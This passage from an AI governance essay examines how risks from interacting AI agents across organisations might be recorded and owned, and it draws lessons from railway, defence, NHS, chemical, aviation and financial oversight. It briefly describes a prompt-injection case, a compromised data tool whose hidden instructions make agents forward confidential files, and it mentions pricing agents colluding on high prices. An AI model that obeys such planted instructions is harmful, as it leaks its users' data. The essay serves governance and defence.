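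A sample risk register in *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a proposed governance framework for AI agents, includes a nearly complete interaction scenario, in which a doctor's agent and a pharmacy's agent unintentionally coordinate and authorise a prescription without the required oversight. The register has columns for the capability, the risk, its category and an example, but none for the risk's owner. The hospital is the obvious owner if it runs both agents, but if the pharmacy is a separate business, each side might reasonably assume that the other had checked the prescription.

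### The case for the platform operator

In shared environments, the platform operator can often see and stop problems that the deployers can't. Reid and colleagues describe a market with a few sellers and many customers' agents, in which one small price cut makes many agents switch sellers at once. Suppose three electricity suppliers on a comparison site have 3,000 customers each, and every customer's agent moves to the cheapest supplier each evening. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and 6,000 new customers arrive overnight. It has bought electricity for only 3,000, so it has to buy the rest at a higher cost and raise its price. The next evening, all 9,000 customers move to the cheaper of the other two suppliers, which then has the same problem.

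Each agent's log shows a saving, and each supplier's records show customers arriving and leaving, but not the cycle across all three suppliers. The comparison site records every switch. It is also the only party that can slow the whole cycle, because a household that held its agent back would pay more while everyone else carried on switching. Reid and colleagues suggest compulsory delays. If every switch took three days, the customers would still move together, but the suppliers would have time to prepare. If the site gave each customer a random wait of up to 30 days, the first 6,000 switches would be spread over the month at about 200 a day. By the same reasoning as before, this risk belongs on the comparison site's register.

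Deployers should record some of the failures that happen in shared environments. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on a marketplace, then notices during the negotiations that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new one. The company could have prevented this on its own by making the agent check again before committing. The same thing could have happened with a human seller, so the company should record it as an ordinary fault in one agent.

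For failures that do arise between organisations, Reid and colleagues divide the controls between the deployers and the shared framework. Where a platform operator runs that framework, the division looks like this:

| Failure | What a deployer can do alone | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Two organisations' agents read a message differently | Tell its agent to ask when something is unclear | Define key terms, enforce message formats and run joint tests |
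| Malicious instructions spread between agents | Filter what its agent reads and limit its permissions | Restrict agents to monitored channels and trace where instructions came from |
| Agents exhaust a shared resource | No control listed | Set quotas or prices, and pause use when stocks run low |
| Agents settle on high prices | Monitor and test its own agent | Make that monitoring compulsory and look for synchronised price changes |
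| Agents all react at once | No control listed | Impose delays and pause activity |

For two of the five failures, Reid and colleagues list nothing that a deployer could usefully do alone. A deployer that held back from a shared resource would soon lose out to others that didn't. In the case of collusion, deployers can monitor their own pricing agents, but they profit from high prices, so somebody has to make them do it.

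If every glove buyer ordered through one marketplace, its operator would also know how many agents were buying, a number the hospital groups lacked. It could then lower each agent's limit whenever a new one joined, and pause orders when stocks ran low. Reid and colleagues advise keeping the trigger for a pause secret so that agents can't plan around it. An agent that knew orders would stop when stocks fell to 30 pallets might hurry to buy before then.

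Platform operators are also better placed to run joint tests, because they can require all participants to test their actual agents together as a condition of entry. A deployer usually has to simulate the other agents, perhaps by running copies of its own.

### Where the operator falls short

An operator may earn more when its users do worse, depending on how it charges them. In the two-seller market that many of the pricing experiments used, the competitive price was $1.47, and Keppo and colleagues' agents reached $1.80. At the higher price, customers buy about 13% fewer units but spend about 6% more in total. A marketplace that took a percentage of sales would earn about 6% more, while one that charged a fixed fee per unit would earn about 13% less. A comparison site that charged for each switch would earn more if 9,000 customers changed supplier every night.

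Competition can limit this, because users who notice the harm may move to another marketplace. But customers rarely know what the competitive price would have been, and losing them is less of a threat to a dominant marketplace. Operators may also run agents of their own. Reid and colleagues treat such an operator as another participant, which makes sense for analysing how the agents interact. This works less well for a register, because the operator would be assessing its own agent alongside its competitors'.

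Even a conscientious operator sees only its own platform. Suppose the glove wholesaler lists the same 100 pallets on two marketplaces, each with two agents buying. Each operator sets aside 20 pallets for the clinic and allows its two agents 40 each, so the four agents can order 160 pallets in total. Each operator has repeated the hospital groups' original mistake because it can't see the other marketplace. An operator can also stop an agent only on its own platform. Sage's ban on o3, for example, applied only within the AI Village.

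An operator may also lack the power to set terms for every agent that arrives. Sellers on a marketplace normally have accounts and contracts with it, but a customer's agent may come from a company that has not agreed to any terms. Amazon tried to keep out the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI search company, and won a temporary ban, which a US appeals court lifted in August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the judges thought Amazon unlikely to succeed under computer hacking laws. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) explains that they held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed the site through the agent. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September.

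The decision concerned a temporary ban and a claim about hacking, so it doesn't settle what Amazon could require through its contracts with customers. The court also reasonably objected that the ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). An operator with the power to refuse any agent could block those that help customers find lower prices elsewhere.

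The lack of a contract weakens some controls more than others. An operator can't easily make an outside company take part in a joint test or share its agent's reasoning. But it can apply a quota or a delay to each customer's account, whether a person or an agent places the order. A glove marketplace could therefore keep the risk of empty warehouses in its register and act on it without knowing which buyers were agents, as long as the gloves weren't also sold elsewhere.

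## How do other industries record hazards shared between organisations?

Two marketplaces that list the same gloves could each keep a careful risk register and still together sell more pairs than the warehouse holds. Older industries have similar problems. A train and a track that are each safe can be unsafe together, and a fire at one chemical plant can cause an explosion at the plant next door. European railway law has some of the most detailed rules for recording such hazards, because separate companies often run the trains, manage the track and maintain the vehicles.

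### How European railway law handles a shared hazard

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* applies when an organisation changes the railway. It calls that organisation the "proposer", which may be a train company, a track manager, a maintenance firm or a manufacturer. If the change is significant for safety, the proposer must identify and control the hazards, submit the work to an independent assessor and keep a hazard record. The record lists each hazard with its origin, the measures against it, the assumptions behind the assessment and the organisation that must control it.

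Suppose a train company buys new trains that need 1,200 metres to stop from 160 km/h. On one line, drivers get only 1,000 metres' warning of a red signal. The company can't move the signals or lower the speed limit, because the track manager controls both. Annex I of the regulation sets out what happens next:

1. The company, as proposer, writes down who is involved and what each party does to manage risk. It also describes the boundary of the system and its interfaces, the points where different parties have to manage risks together.
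2. The company and the track manager look for hazards at their interface together, and the company coordinates the work.
3. The company enters the stopping problem in its hazard record and asks the track manager to take it over. The transfer needs the track manager's agreement, and the company can't assign it a task outside its responsibility and control.
4. The track manager evaluates the risk. It might lower the limit to 140 km/h, from which the trains would stop in about 920 metres.
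5. The company may treat the hazard as controlled in its own record only when the track manager has made that evaluation and everyone concerned has agreed on the solution.

The last step would have helped in the glove case, where the first hospital group's entry looked complete even though the group couldn't control the risk. Under the railway rule, the entry would have stayed open until the other hospital group or the wholesaler had evaluated the risk and agreed what to do. An auditor could find such problems by looking for old entries that still need somebody's agreement.

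The regulation also covers measures that turn out to be inadequate. If a maintenance firm discovers that the new speed signs stand too close to the signals, it must tell the train company, which must tell the track manager. The track manager must then tell everyone affected, including anyone it knows to be running another system that relies on the same measure. The warning can therefore reach companies that the maintenance firm has never heard of.

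If the parties can't agree, the proposer has to find a solution. The regulation doesn't give it power to impose one on the track manager, but it has a strong reason to settle because it must declare in writing that all the identified hazards are under control. The safety authority relies on that declaration when it decides whether to let new vehicles into service. If the track manager refused to lower the limit, the train company could run its own trains more slowly, fit better brakes or give up the purchase. Putting the burden on whoever wants the change seems a sensible default. A hospital group that switches on an ordering agent doesn't have to make any such declaration to the other buyers.

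The proposer decides for itself whether a change is significant, using six criteria including novelty, complexity and how hard the change would be to reverse. Under another, "additionality", the proposer must count recent safety-related changes that each seemed too small to matter. Small changes added up in a similar way with the gloves, where the safe limit for each agent falls whenever another joins. Each hospital would probably have called its own agent a minor change. The criterion would need adapting, though, because a railway company counts earlier changes to the system it is assessing, and a hospital might not know that the other agents exist.

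### What happened when railway companies used the rules

Jovicic (2018) reviewed the method for the EU's railway agency in *Report on the return of Experience (REX)*. The agency sent questionnaires to 115 safety authorities, certification bodies and independent assessors, and 38 replied. According to the respondents, at most 10% to 15% of train companies, track managers and maintenance firms understood the method and applied it correctly. In those companies, specialist staff used it from the start of a project and did more to involve the other parties in managing shared risks.

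Most companies avoided the full procedure. They classed only 2% to 5% of changes as significant, partly because a significant change meant paying an independent assessor, and partly because they feared exposing internal problems. When companies did follow the procedure, the shared hazards were among the weakest parts of their work. The failures that Jovicic describes have fairly obvious equivalents among AI agents:

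| What went wrong on the railways | What it might look like with AI agents |
|---|---|
| Each company assessed its own part, and nobody properly documented the boundary between the parts | Two hospital groups each test their own ordering agent |
| The proposer wrote the safety conditions alone and sent them to the other parties at the end | A developer issues rules for using its model without asking deployers whether they can follow them |
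| The sender passed on a safety measure without the hazard that explained it | A marketplace caps each agent at 40 pallets, and a new manager who doesn't know why raises the cap |
| Manufacturers turned design errors into operating rules for their customers | A developer tells deployers to check every message for a fault that it could correct in the model |
| A company that noticed another company's uncontrolled risk didn't feel obliged to report it | The wholesaler's analyst sees the pattern in the orders and tells nobody |

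Some train companies and track managers paid a supplier to carry out the whole assessment. Their contracts might require the supplier to involve everyone affected by the change, but the supplier could not make the others take part. A software firm that installs an agent for a hospital would likewise be unable to make the hospital's trading partners take part.

Companies also tended to write the hazard record at the end of a project, when the design was already fixed. The records often omitted the name of the person who had to carry out a measure, the deadline, or the hazard's status as open or closed. Few companies kept using the record once the trains were running.

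Jovicic concluded that the method was effective and that most companies hadn't had enough time to learn it. That is a generous reading of the evidence, because the companies that did well tended to be large and already experienced in managing risk, and might have done well under other rules too. The review also relied on the opinions of regulators and assessors, and did not compare accident rates. It does show that a good transfer rule won't achieve much if the organisations that should use it can decide that it doesn't apply to them. The agency began preparing a wider review of its safety methods in *CSM Review vision document* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025).

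### One manager above the contractors

Military buyers can avoid some of these disputes because a single official may have authority over all the contractors. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), also known as MIL-STD-882E, is the standard whose eight required hazard-log items Thacker listed. It gives a programme manager both "responsibility for and authority to accomplish program objectives" in developing, producing and sustaining a system, which is close to ISO's definition of a risk owner.

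The contractor and the government both have access to one hazard tracking system, so neither has to wait for the other to send a warning. Before a known hazard can affect anyone, an official of suitable rank must accept the risk. For the two highest levels of risk, a user representative of similar rank must also agree. During tests and other events before the system enters service, this representative comes from the organisation responsible for the people and equipment at risk. A similar rule for the ordering agents would have given the clinic a formal say before the agents went live.

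The standard also has a separate analysis for a "system-of-systems", a set of interdependent systems that together provide some capability. One example is a ship, its helicopter and the data link between them. This analysis is compulsory only if a contract includes it, so somebody on the buying side has to foresee that the combination may be dangerous and appoint an organisation as integrator to do the work.

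AcqNotes' *Element 8 Manage Life-Cycle Risk* says the programme office must keep the hazard records up to date as interfaces, users and software change after the system enters service. One way it suggests is to include risk staff in the process that approves changes. This would suit a company that runs all its own agents, since it could stop any department from updating an agent until the risk staff had looked at the other agents.

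### Connected hazard logs in English hospitals

England's health service divides responsibility for recording health IT hazards between suppliers and customers that don't share a manager. The standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to keep a hazard log and explain why the product is safe. DCB0160 requires the hospital or other care organisation to do the same for the way it uses the product. Each organisation must appoint its own clinical safety officer.

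The two logs connect where a manufacturer can't control a risk alone. Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* that the manufacturer must tell the hospital about any "transferred risk control measures" and give it a report on the product's safety. The hospital must then assess those measures and put them in place. In the *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, a manufacturer found 34 potential hazards in software for referring patients and classed nine as matters for implementation, so those nine depended on what each hospital did with the software.

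The manufacturer can write one safety case for a product and reuse it with every customer, but each customer must assess its own circumstances. This is reasonable for a fault in an AI model that many deployers share, but less useful for the glove shortage. If 50 hospitals use one manufacturer's agent, the standards connect each of the 50 hospital logs to the manufacturer's log, but they don't connect the logs of any of the 1,225 possible pairs of hospitals.

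A hospital might not assess an ordering agent at all. The standards define health IT broadly enough to include purchasing software, but later guidance limits them to products that affect patients' direct care in real or near-real time (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*). A hospital could therefore reasonably decide that buying gloves for next month is outside the standards.

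Oskrochi's team also sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England to measure how often they had the required documents. Of these, 178 reported 14,747 products in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Where the organisations gave details of compliance, 17.3% of the products had safety reports under both standards and 70.1% had neither. No central body monitors compliance. A hospital can't easily carry out a transferred safety measure without the document that describes it, though missing paperwork doesn't prove that a product is dangerous.

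This may be partly because the duty is weaker than it sounds. Oskrochi and colleagues call both standards mandatory, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says care organisations must "have regard to" the current versions. Future versions will probably use newer legal powers to require compliance. All 11 of the review's focus groups found gaps, including in AI governance, complex interactions between systems and collaboration across organisations. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the official page for DCB0160, gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for a consultation on changes.

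### When an authority looks for the dangerous neighbours

Railway companies and hospitals usually know who they are dealing with, but a chemical plant's operator may not know what the plant across the road keeps in its tanks. The EU's Seveso III Directive of 2012, which covers sites with large quantities of dangerous substances, therefore gives a public authority the job of finding shared hazards.

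Suppose a fuel depot and a fertiliser warehouse stand 250 metres apart. Each operator has assessed its own site, and each site is acceptably safe on its own. But a tank explosion at the depot could throw burning debris 300 metres and set off the fertiliser. The directive calls this a domino effect. Operators must tell the authority which dangerous substances they hold, how much of each, and what they know about their surroundings. The authority uses this information and its own inspections to identify groups of sites whose location and contents make a major accident more likely or more serious.

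Once the authority has told operators, such as those of the depot and the warehouse, that their sites form a group, they must exchange suitable information and account for the combined danger in their safety policies, safety reports and emergency plans. They must also cooperate in informing the public and neighbouring sites outside the directive's scope. Each operator still keeps its own documents and remains responsible for its own site.

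This solves the problem of the unnoticed risk better than the railway rules do, because neither operator has to suspect anything. An authority that knew both hospital groups' purchasing limits and the wholesaler's stock could have found the glove shortage by comparing the combined limits with the stock. But it is difficult to decide which agents count as neighbours. Chemical sites have fixed addresses, so an inspector can measure the distance between them. Two agents in different countries may endanger each other because they buy from the same warehouse, follow the same price or run on the same model. An agent's neighbours can also change in an afternoon if it switches suppliers.

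### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were on a collision course at the same altitude over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that coordinates by radio between aircraft so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their TCAS issued an order to climb, and the Boeing's issued an order to descend.

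The Russian crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided near the town of Überlingen about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

TCAS had no information about the controller's instruction, and the controller's screen didn't show the TCAS orders. In their 2004 report, the German investigators criticised the late warning, the staffing in Zurich and the Russian crew's decision to go against TCAS. They also found that the aviation industry had not integrated TCAS well enough into the rest of its system, and that the published rules on using it were incomplete and partly contradictory. Nobody had fully dealt with the shared hazard of a controller and TCAS giving conflicting orders.

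TCAS could sometimes reverse its orders to both aircraft if one crew didn't follow them, which in this case would have told the Boeing to climb. But the software could fail to do this when the aircraft were both climbing or both descending and stayed within 100 feet of each other's height, a weakness that specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, had identified in 2000. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft had narrowly missed each other after one crew followed a controller's order instead of the opposite one from TCAS, and the sudden manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

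Eurocontrol's specialists did give the reversal problem its own entry, safety issue SA01, and proposed a correction in change proposal CP112. Aviation authorities dealt with the conflicting orders first. In November 2003 ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, clarified in its procedures that pilots should follow TCAS even when a controller says the opposite. Standards bodies approved the corrected software, version 7.1, in 2008. The EU required existing aircraft to have it by December 2015, 15 years after the specialists found the problem.

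This timetable is discouraging because aviation has advantages that AI agents lack. Every aircraft with TCAS followed a common standard, a few companies made the equipment, and regulators could ground an aircraft that didn't comply. Specialists had recorded the problem before the collision and knew roughly how to correct it. The delay came from agreeing on the change, testing it and getting it into thousands of aircraft. Correcting a hosted AI model would take far less time, but a developer that changed how its agents negotiate would have to consider every other agent they might meet.

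### Do the same assumptions hold for AI agents?

Each arrangement depends on conditions that its designers could mostly take for granted:

| Arrangement | Who the parties are | What keeps the interface stable | Who has authority over them | When they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European railways | Companies that the proposer can name | Assessment of significant changes | Safety authorities | Before the change enters service |
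| US defence | Contractors and military users | The programme's control over changes | The programme manager | During design, then at each acceptance of risk |
| English health IT | A manufacturer and its customers | A new assessment when the product changes | NHS England, with little monitoring | Before the hospital uses the product |
| Seveso III | Sites that notify an authority | Fixed locations and declared contents | The national authority | After the authority identifies the group |
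| TCAS | Any aircraft with the equipment | One technical standard | Aviation regulators | Years before the aircraft meet |

AI agents that work for one company, or on a marketplace with strict entry rules, can meet most of these conditions. The conditions are much harder to meet in an open environment, where an agent may arrive without warning.

A railway company can transfer a hazard because it can find out who manages the track. A shop that gets 1,000 complaints about late deliveries often can't tell which came from agents, or who deployed them, so it has nobody to send the entry to. The Royal College of Physicians' *Record standards safety case* (2015) dealt with unknown recipients by passing the remaining risk in its standards for patient records to whoever implemented them, along with a hazard log as guidance. That is better than passing on no information, but under the railway rule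 none of those hazards would count as controlled, because no recipient had evaluated them and agreed to a solution. Under the Seveso approach, the parties don't need to find each other, but no authority receives a similar list of deployed agents and their purchasing limits.

Interfaces between agents also change more often than the ones in these industries. Suppose a hospital's agent deals with agents from ten other organisations, each of the 11 agents runs on a different model, and each developer updates its model every two months. That makes 66 updates a year, or more than one a week, and any of them could change how the agents interact. Reassessing every update with all the organisations concerned would be impractical, but if the hospital treated each one as insignificant, it would repeat what most railway companies did.

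A shared regulator is less common too. Both hospital groups may answer to the same health regulator, but the wholesaler probably doesn't, and a competition authority would deal with the wholesalers' prices. Some agents will come from other countries. Even where a regulator exists, it may not do much with the record. Of the 28 national safety authorities in the railway survey, 16 didn't reply, although the law required them to help.

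The shortage of time is the hardest to overcome. The trading programs of 2010 reacted to one another within seconds, too quickly for their firms' risk managers to confer. Agreeing in advance is also impractical if each pair of organisations needs its own agreement, because 200 organisations form 19,900 possible pairs, most of which will never meet.

For TCAS, the collision avoidance system on aircraft, standards bodies recorded and solved the problem once for a whole type of encounter. Because they settled the method years earlier, two aircraft that have never met can coordinate within seconds. Deployers of AI agents could do the same for common situations, such as several agents buying from one limited stock. They would agree to follow the same rule, and a single shared risk register entry would cover all of them, including any that joined later.

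Such a rule would also have to establish which instruction takes priority when two conflict. For example, a marketplace may instruct a hospital's ordering agent to pause while the hospital's own settings direct it to buy early because stocks are falling. Pilots had no clear rule for such conflicts until after the Überlingen collision.

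## Are sector or system-level registers needed, and who could keep them?

Somebody would have to write a shared rule for agents that compete for limited stock, keep it up to date and notice when agents stop following it. No single hospital group or wholesaler can do that for all the others. A regulator or industry body could do it if it kept a sector register, which records risks that belong to a whole sector. A system-level register would cover interacting agents in every sector. Finance and aviation have records that come close to sector registers, but nobody appears to keep a system-level register for AI agents.

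### How financial authorities handle a shared risk

In September 2022, funds that managed money for British pension schemes came close to breaking the market for long-term government bonds. The funds had borrowed against their bonds, so when prices fell they had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and forced more sales. The Bank of England stopped the loop by buying £19.3 billion of bonds. The funds were following their own risk rules, much as the AI agents did in the wealth-management simulation, although no AI agents were involved in 2022.

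Four years earlier, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which is responsible for risks to the financial system as a whole, had looked at whether such funds could meet sudden demands for cash. An item reaches its agenda when Bank staff, a regulator or a member spots a weakness that could spread. By law, the committee must publish a report twice a year and give its reasons for using certain powers, as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) explains. It can order the two main financial regulators to use particular tools, such as limits on large mortgages, and recommend action to anyone.

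After the crisis, the committee recommended that the pensions regulator set a minimum safety margin for the funds, and the regulator did so in 2023. The committee therefore owned the assessment but left the control to the regulator. Many of the funds were legally based in Ireland or Luxembourg, so the authorities there had to set requirements too.

The European Systemic Risk Board does similar work for the EU but can't order anyone to act. It issues warnings and recommendations, and whoever receives a recommendation must act on it or explain why not. In 2016 the board warned eight countries about risks in their housing markets. Three years later it sent recommendations to six of them, which made someone in each country accountable for the problem.

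The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments set up in 2009, has even less formal power, because its decisions bind nobody. Yet its yearly list of the world's most important banks has consequences, because its members agreed beforehand that any bank on the list must hold extra capital, and national authorities enforce this. A body without legal powers can keep an effective list if the authorities with those powers have agreed in advance what they will do about each entry.

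### How an aviation hazard gets an owner

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) keeps something closer to an ordinary register. Its safety risk portfolios list "safety issues" for each branch of aviation, such as airlines, helicopters and air traffic control. Suppose pilots at six airlines each misread the same new cockpit warning once or twice. No airline would have enough cases to see a pattern, but EASA might deal with it like this:

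1. The airlines report the incidents, and analysts at EASA and the national authorities notice that they are alike.
2. The analysts add the issue to a portfolio and score its priority.
3. Specialists from the authorities and the industry work out the causes and how well existing measures deal with them.
4. EASA puts the necessary actions into its European Plan for Aviation Safety and states who must carry out each one.
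5. EASA checks that they have done so and goes on monitoring the issue.

Each EU country must copy the relevant risks from the European plan into its own safety plan and tell EASA which risks it has left out and why. If the problem lies in an aircraft's design, EASA can order a correction.

The financial bodies publish assessments and then look for someone to act, whereas EASA's process routinely assigns each action an owner. EASA can do this because nearly everyone who could endanger an airliner needs a licence or certificate, so the authorities know whom to ask. Anyone can deploy an AI agent without one, so the keeper of a register for agent risks might struggle to find the people who should act.

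### What central bankers say about AI agents

Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the speech *Agents of change* at a European Central Bank conference in June. She warned that AI agents might respond alike to the same trigger and so make prices swing further when markets are already under stress. She suggested studying whether markets need something like a circuit breaker that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty models caused a collapse. The Bank has not proposed such a halt.

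The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. When a committee of British MPs accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, the Bank rejected the charge and pointed to this kind of testing, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

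Michael Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised bank runs as a concern in a November speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. According to EconoTimes (2026), he argued that customers' agents might detect signs of strain at a bank, or a better interest rate elsewhere, and move deposits automatically, leaving the bank and its regulators less time to respond.

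Suppose a bank holds £10 billion of deposits and can pay out £2 billion at once. Customers with 30% of the deposits would withdraw their money if they saw signs of trouble. If they withdraw it themselves over ten working days, the bank loses £300 million a day and has more than six days to borrow, sell assets or reassure people. If their agents withdraw it in ten minutes, the £2 billion is gone in under seven minutes, even if the agents are no more likely to withdraw than their owners.

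Bank runs were already getting faster without agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day in March 2023. But a run caused by agents would still meet the test for an interaction risk, because every agent would be doing its job, and one agent moving one customer's savings would harm nobody.

Barr's suggested safeguards deal with only part of this. They include checks that the customer has consented to each action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values, according to a Hong Kong newspaper report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). Large banks have already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission, and consent checks are useful against that. These checks would not slow a run by agents that all had permission, but a technical limit could, for instance by making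 agents wait before moving large sums.

No financial authority appears to have turned any of this into a formal register entry with an owner and a control. The Financial Policy Committee came closest in April 2025 with an assessment that covered AI systems taking similar positions in markets, but its main response was to keep monitoring. The Financial Stability Board was consulting in June 2026 on good practice for firms that adopt AI.

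The Federal Reserve's stability report includes a list of prominent risks. In the November 2026 edition, 87% of the people surveyed named AI, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The respondents were worried about cyberattacks, complicated AI financing and a fall in AI companies' earnings, not about agents affecting one another, so the result is not strong support for an entry on risks between agents. There were probably few respondents, since an earlier autumn edition of the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* surveyed 23 people and the spring 2026 edition surveyed 20. The earlier edition also warned readers not to take the answers as the Federal Reserve's own view. The list therefore records what market professionals worry about, and listing a risk does not oblige anyone at the central bank to act on it.

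### Competition authorities and high prices

A competition authority could keep the entry on two wholesalers' high glove prices. But tacit collusion is usually lawful, so the authority would need the power to act when no firm has broken the law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can do this by investigating a whole market and imposing remedies, and Germany's Federal Cartel Office gained a similar power in 2023.

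The German office also has unusually good information about petrol prices, because petrol stations have had to report every price change to it within minutes since 2013. Economists could study how pricing software affected the German petrol market partly because of this record. No authority has a similar record for surgical gloves, whose prices are often agreed privately between a wholesaler and a hospital.

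Publishing prices could raise them, though. The German office passes petrol prices on to apps for drivers, and rival stations can read the apps too. In experiments, pricing agents charged less when they couldn't see rivals' prices. A competition authority that kept a register of pricing risks would do well to collect detailed prices but publish as few as possible, or at least publish them late.

A competition authority would still be an awkward choice to keep a register of risks other than those involving prices. It has little reason to track whether a hospital's agent empties a warehouse, and firms may hesitate to volunteer information to a body that could fine them.

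### Agents that no sector covers

Suppose agents at a bank, a hospital and a power company all use a popular online tool that supplies market data to any agent that requests it. An attacker changes the tool so that its responses contain hidden instructions to forward confidential files. Reid and colleagues describe a compromise of this kind that, within hours, reaches dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. The bank, the hospital and the power company would each report a data leak to a different regulator, and none of those regulators oversees the tool.

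This is the problem with open environments, the tier with no central authority. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, written with Harry Law, Bariach (2026) compares them to a fishing ground without a harbourmaster. A hundred boats hear a warning that whales are nearby. Ninety turn back and the other ten come home with the catch, so fewer captains will turn back next time. This is an illustration, not evidence, but it explains why better-behaved agents might not be enough, because a deployer whose restrained agent keeps losing out has a reason to replace it.

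Reid and colleagues identify several functions that nobody performs in an open environment, though somebody does in a governed one. The three that matter most to a register's keeper are issuing identities, halting agents across platforms and monitoring the whole agent population.

An agent's identity would connect it to a person or organisation that answers for it. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted body issues identities based on them. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents but have little reason to issue them to anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own computers have no issuer. Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, largely solved a similar problem with the certificates that secure connections to websites, but no equivalent exists for agents. Identities are also hard to withdraw because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who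 might check one that it is no longer valid.

A count of agents can be misleading without knowing who runs them. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could connect them to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. Reid and colleagues treat this as evidence that people fabricated identities. The figures alone don't prove that, because someone may have an honest reason to run many agents, but 88 agents agreeing with one another might still represent one person's opinion.

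The same difficulty would make rationing fail. After setting aside 20 pallets for the clinic, the glove wholesaler has 80 to share. Suppose it divides them equally among the agents that ask, and the two hospital groups send one agent each while a third buyer sends eight. Each agent gets eight pallets, so the third buyer gets 64. Each hospital group gets only eight, although it needs 20. If the wholesaler could tell that there were only three buyers, it could give each of them 26.

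Payments are a partial exception. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets a cardholder authorise an agent to buy things. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can all recognise that an agent made the purchase, so a card network could count purchases by agents across many shops. It would miss everything agents do without paying by card, including most of what happened on Moltbook.

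Halting agents is comparatively simple on one exchange, as the five-second pause in the 2010 crash showed. To stop a failure that spreads through many platforms at once, their operators would have to act together, and they have no forum to arrange this. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's agents and cost them business, especially if the alarm was false.

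Monitoring has the same gap. A marketplace's operator can watch every agent that trades there, but no operator sits between agents on the open internet. Methods for combining partial observations from volunteers are at an early stage. The software tools that agents use are also changing quickly. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on one common type, in which the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, mostly because of coding agents. So agents increasingly depend on tools that other agents wrote, and there may be no one reviewing the tools that a directory lists.

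A register can't supply any of these functions by itself. Its keeper would need some of them, because it is hard to name an owner for an agent that nobody can identify. But an entry could record that no one can halt a compromised tool across platforms, which would at least give somebody the job of finding out who should be able to.

### Catalogues and registers

The best-known collection of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere launched in 2024. They took 777 risks from 43 published frameworks and sorted them by cause and by subject. In 2025 they added a category for multi-agent risks. Readers can find interaction risks that other people have identified there.

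The repository is a catalogue, however, and not a register. It describes kinds of risk that could arise anywhere, and its editors have no say over any agent. Nobody has to accept an entry, reduce the risk or report on progress. The difference is easiest to see in how each would treat the glove problem:

| | Catalogue | Sector or system-level register |
|---|---|---|
| What the entry describes | Agents may exhaust a shared resource | Ordering agents may exhaust regional stocks of surgical gloves |
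| Why someone adds it | A published work mentions it | The keeper judges that it could happen in the keeper's sector or country |
| Who answers for it | Nobody | A named authority |
| When someone changes it | When the literature changes | When the risk, the controls or the owner changes |

A register's keeper can still use a catalogue as a checklist. But a government could cite one as proof that someone is managing these risks, even though adding more risks to a catalogue of 777 would not make any of them less likely.

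### Who could keep a system-level register?

Whoever keeps such a register would need to be able to find out how agents from different organisations affect one another. They would also need the authority to make someone act, independence from firms that profit from the risk, and a reach that covers all the agents involved. None of the obvious candidates meets all four requirements.

| Candidate | Sight | Authority | Independence | Reach |
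|---|---|---|---|---|
| National risk register | Moderate, through government departments | Strong for anything a department controls | Good | One country, all sectors |
| AI safety or security institute | Good for models, weaker for deployed agents | Weak, since it mostly relies on cooperation | Good, though it needs developers' goodwill | One country, all sectors |
| EU AI Office | Good for the largest models | Strong over those models' developers | Good | The EU market |
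| Standards body | Good on methods, poor on incidents | None unless a law or contract requires the standard | Mixed, because firms' staff help to write the standards | Worldwide |
| Industry consortium | Potentially the best | Over members only | Poor | Its members, wherever they are |
| International body | Whatever its members share | Usually none | Good, apart from national rivalries | The widest |

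National risk registers have the great advantage of already assigning owners. The British government's register rates a reasonable worst case for each risk and assigns the risk to a lead department. But governments designed these registers for emergencies such as floods and pandemics. A coordinated failure of trading agents might qualify, but a glove price that stays 20% too high for ten years would not. The British government treats AI in general as a chronic risk, one that builds up over years, and covers such risks in a separate publication.

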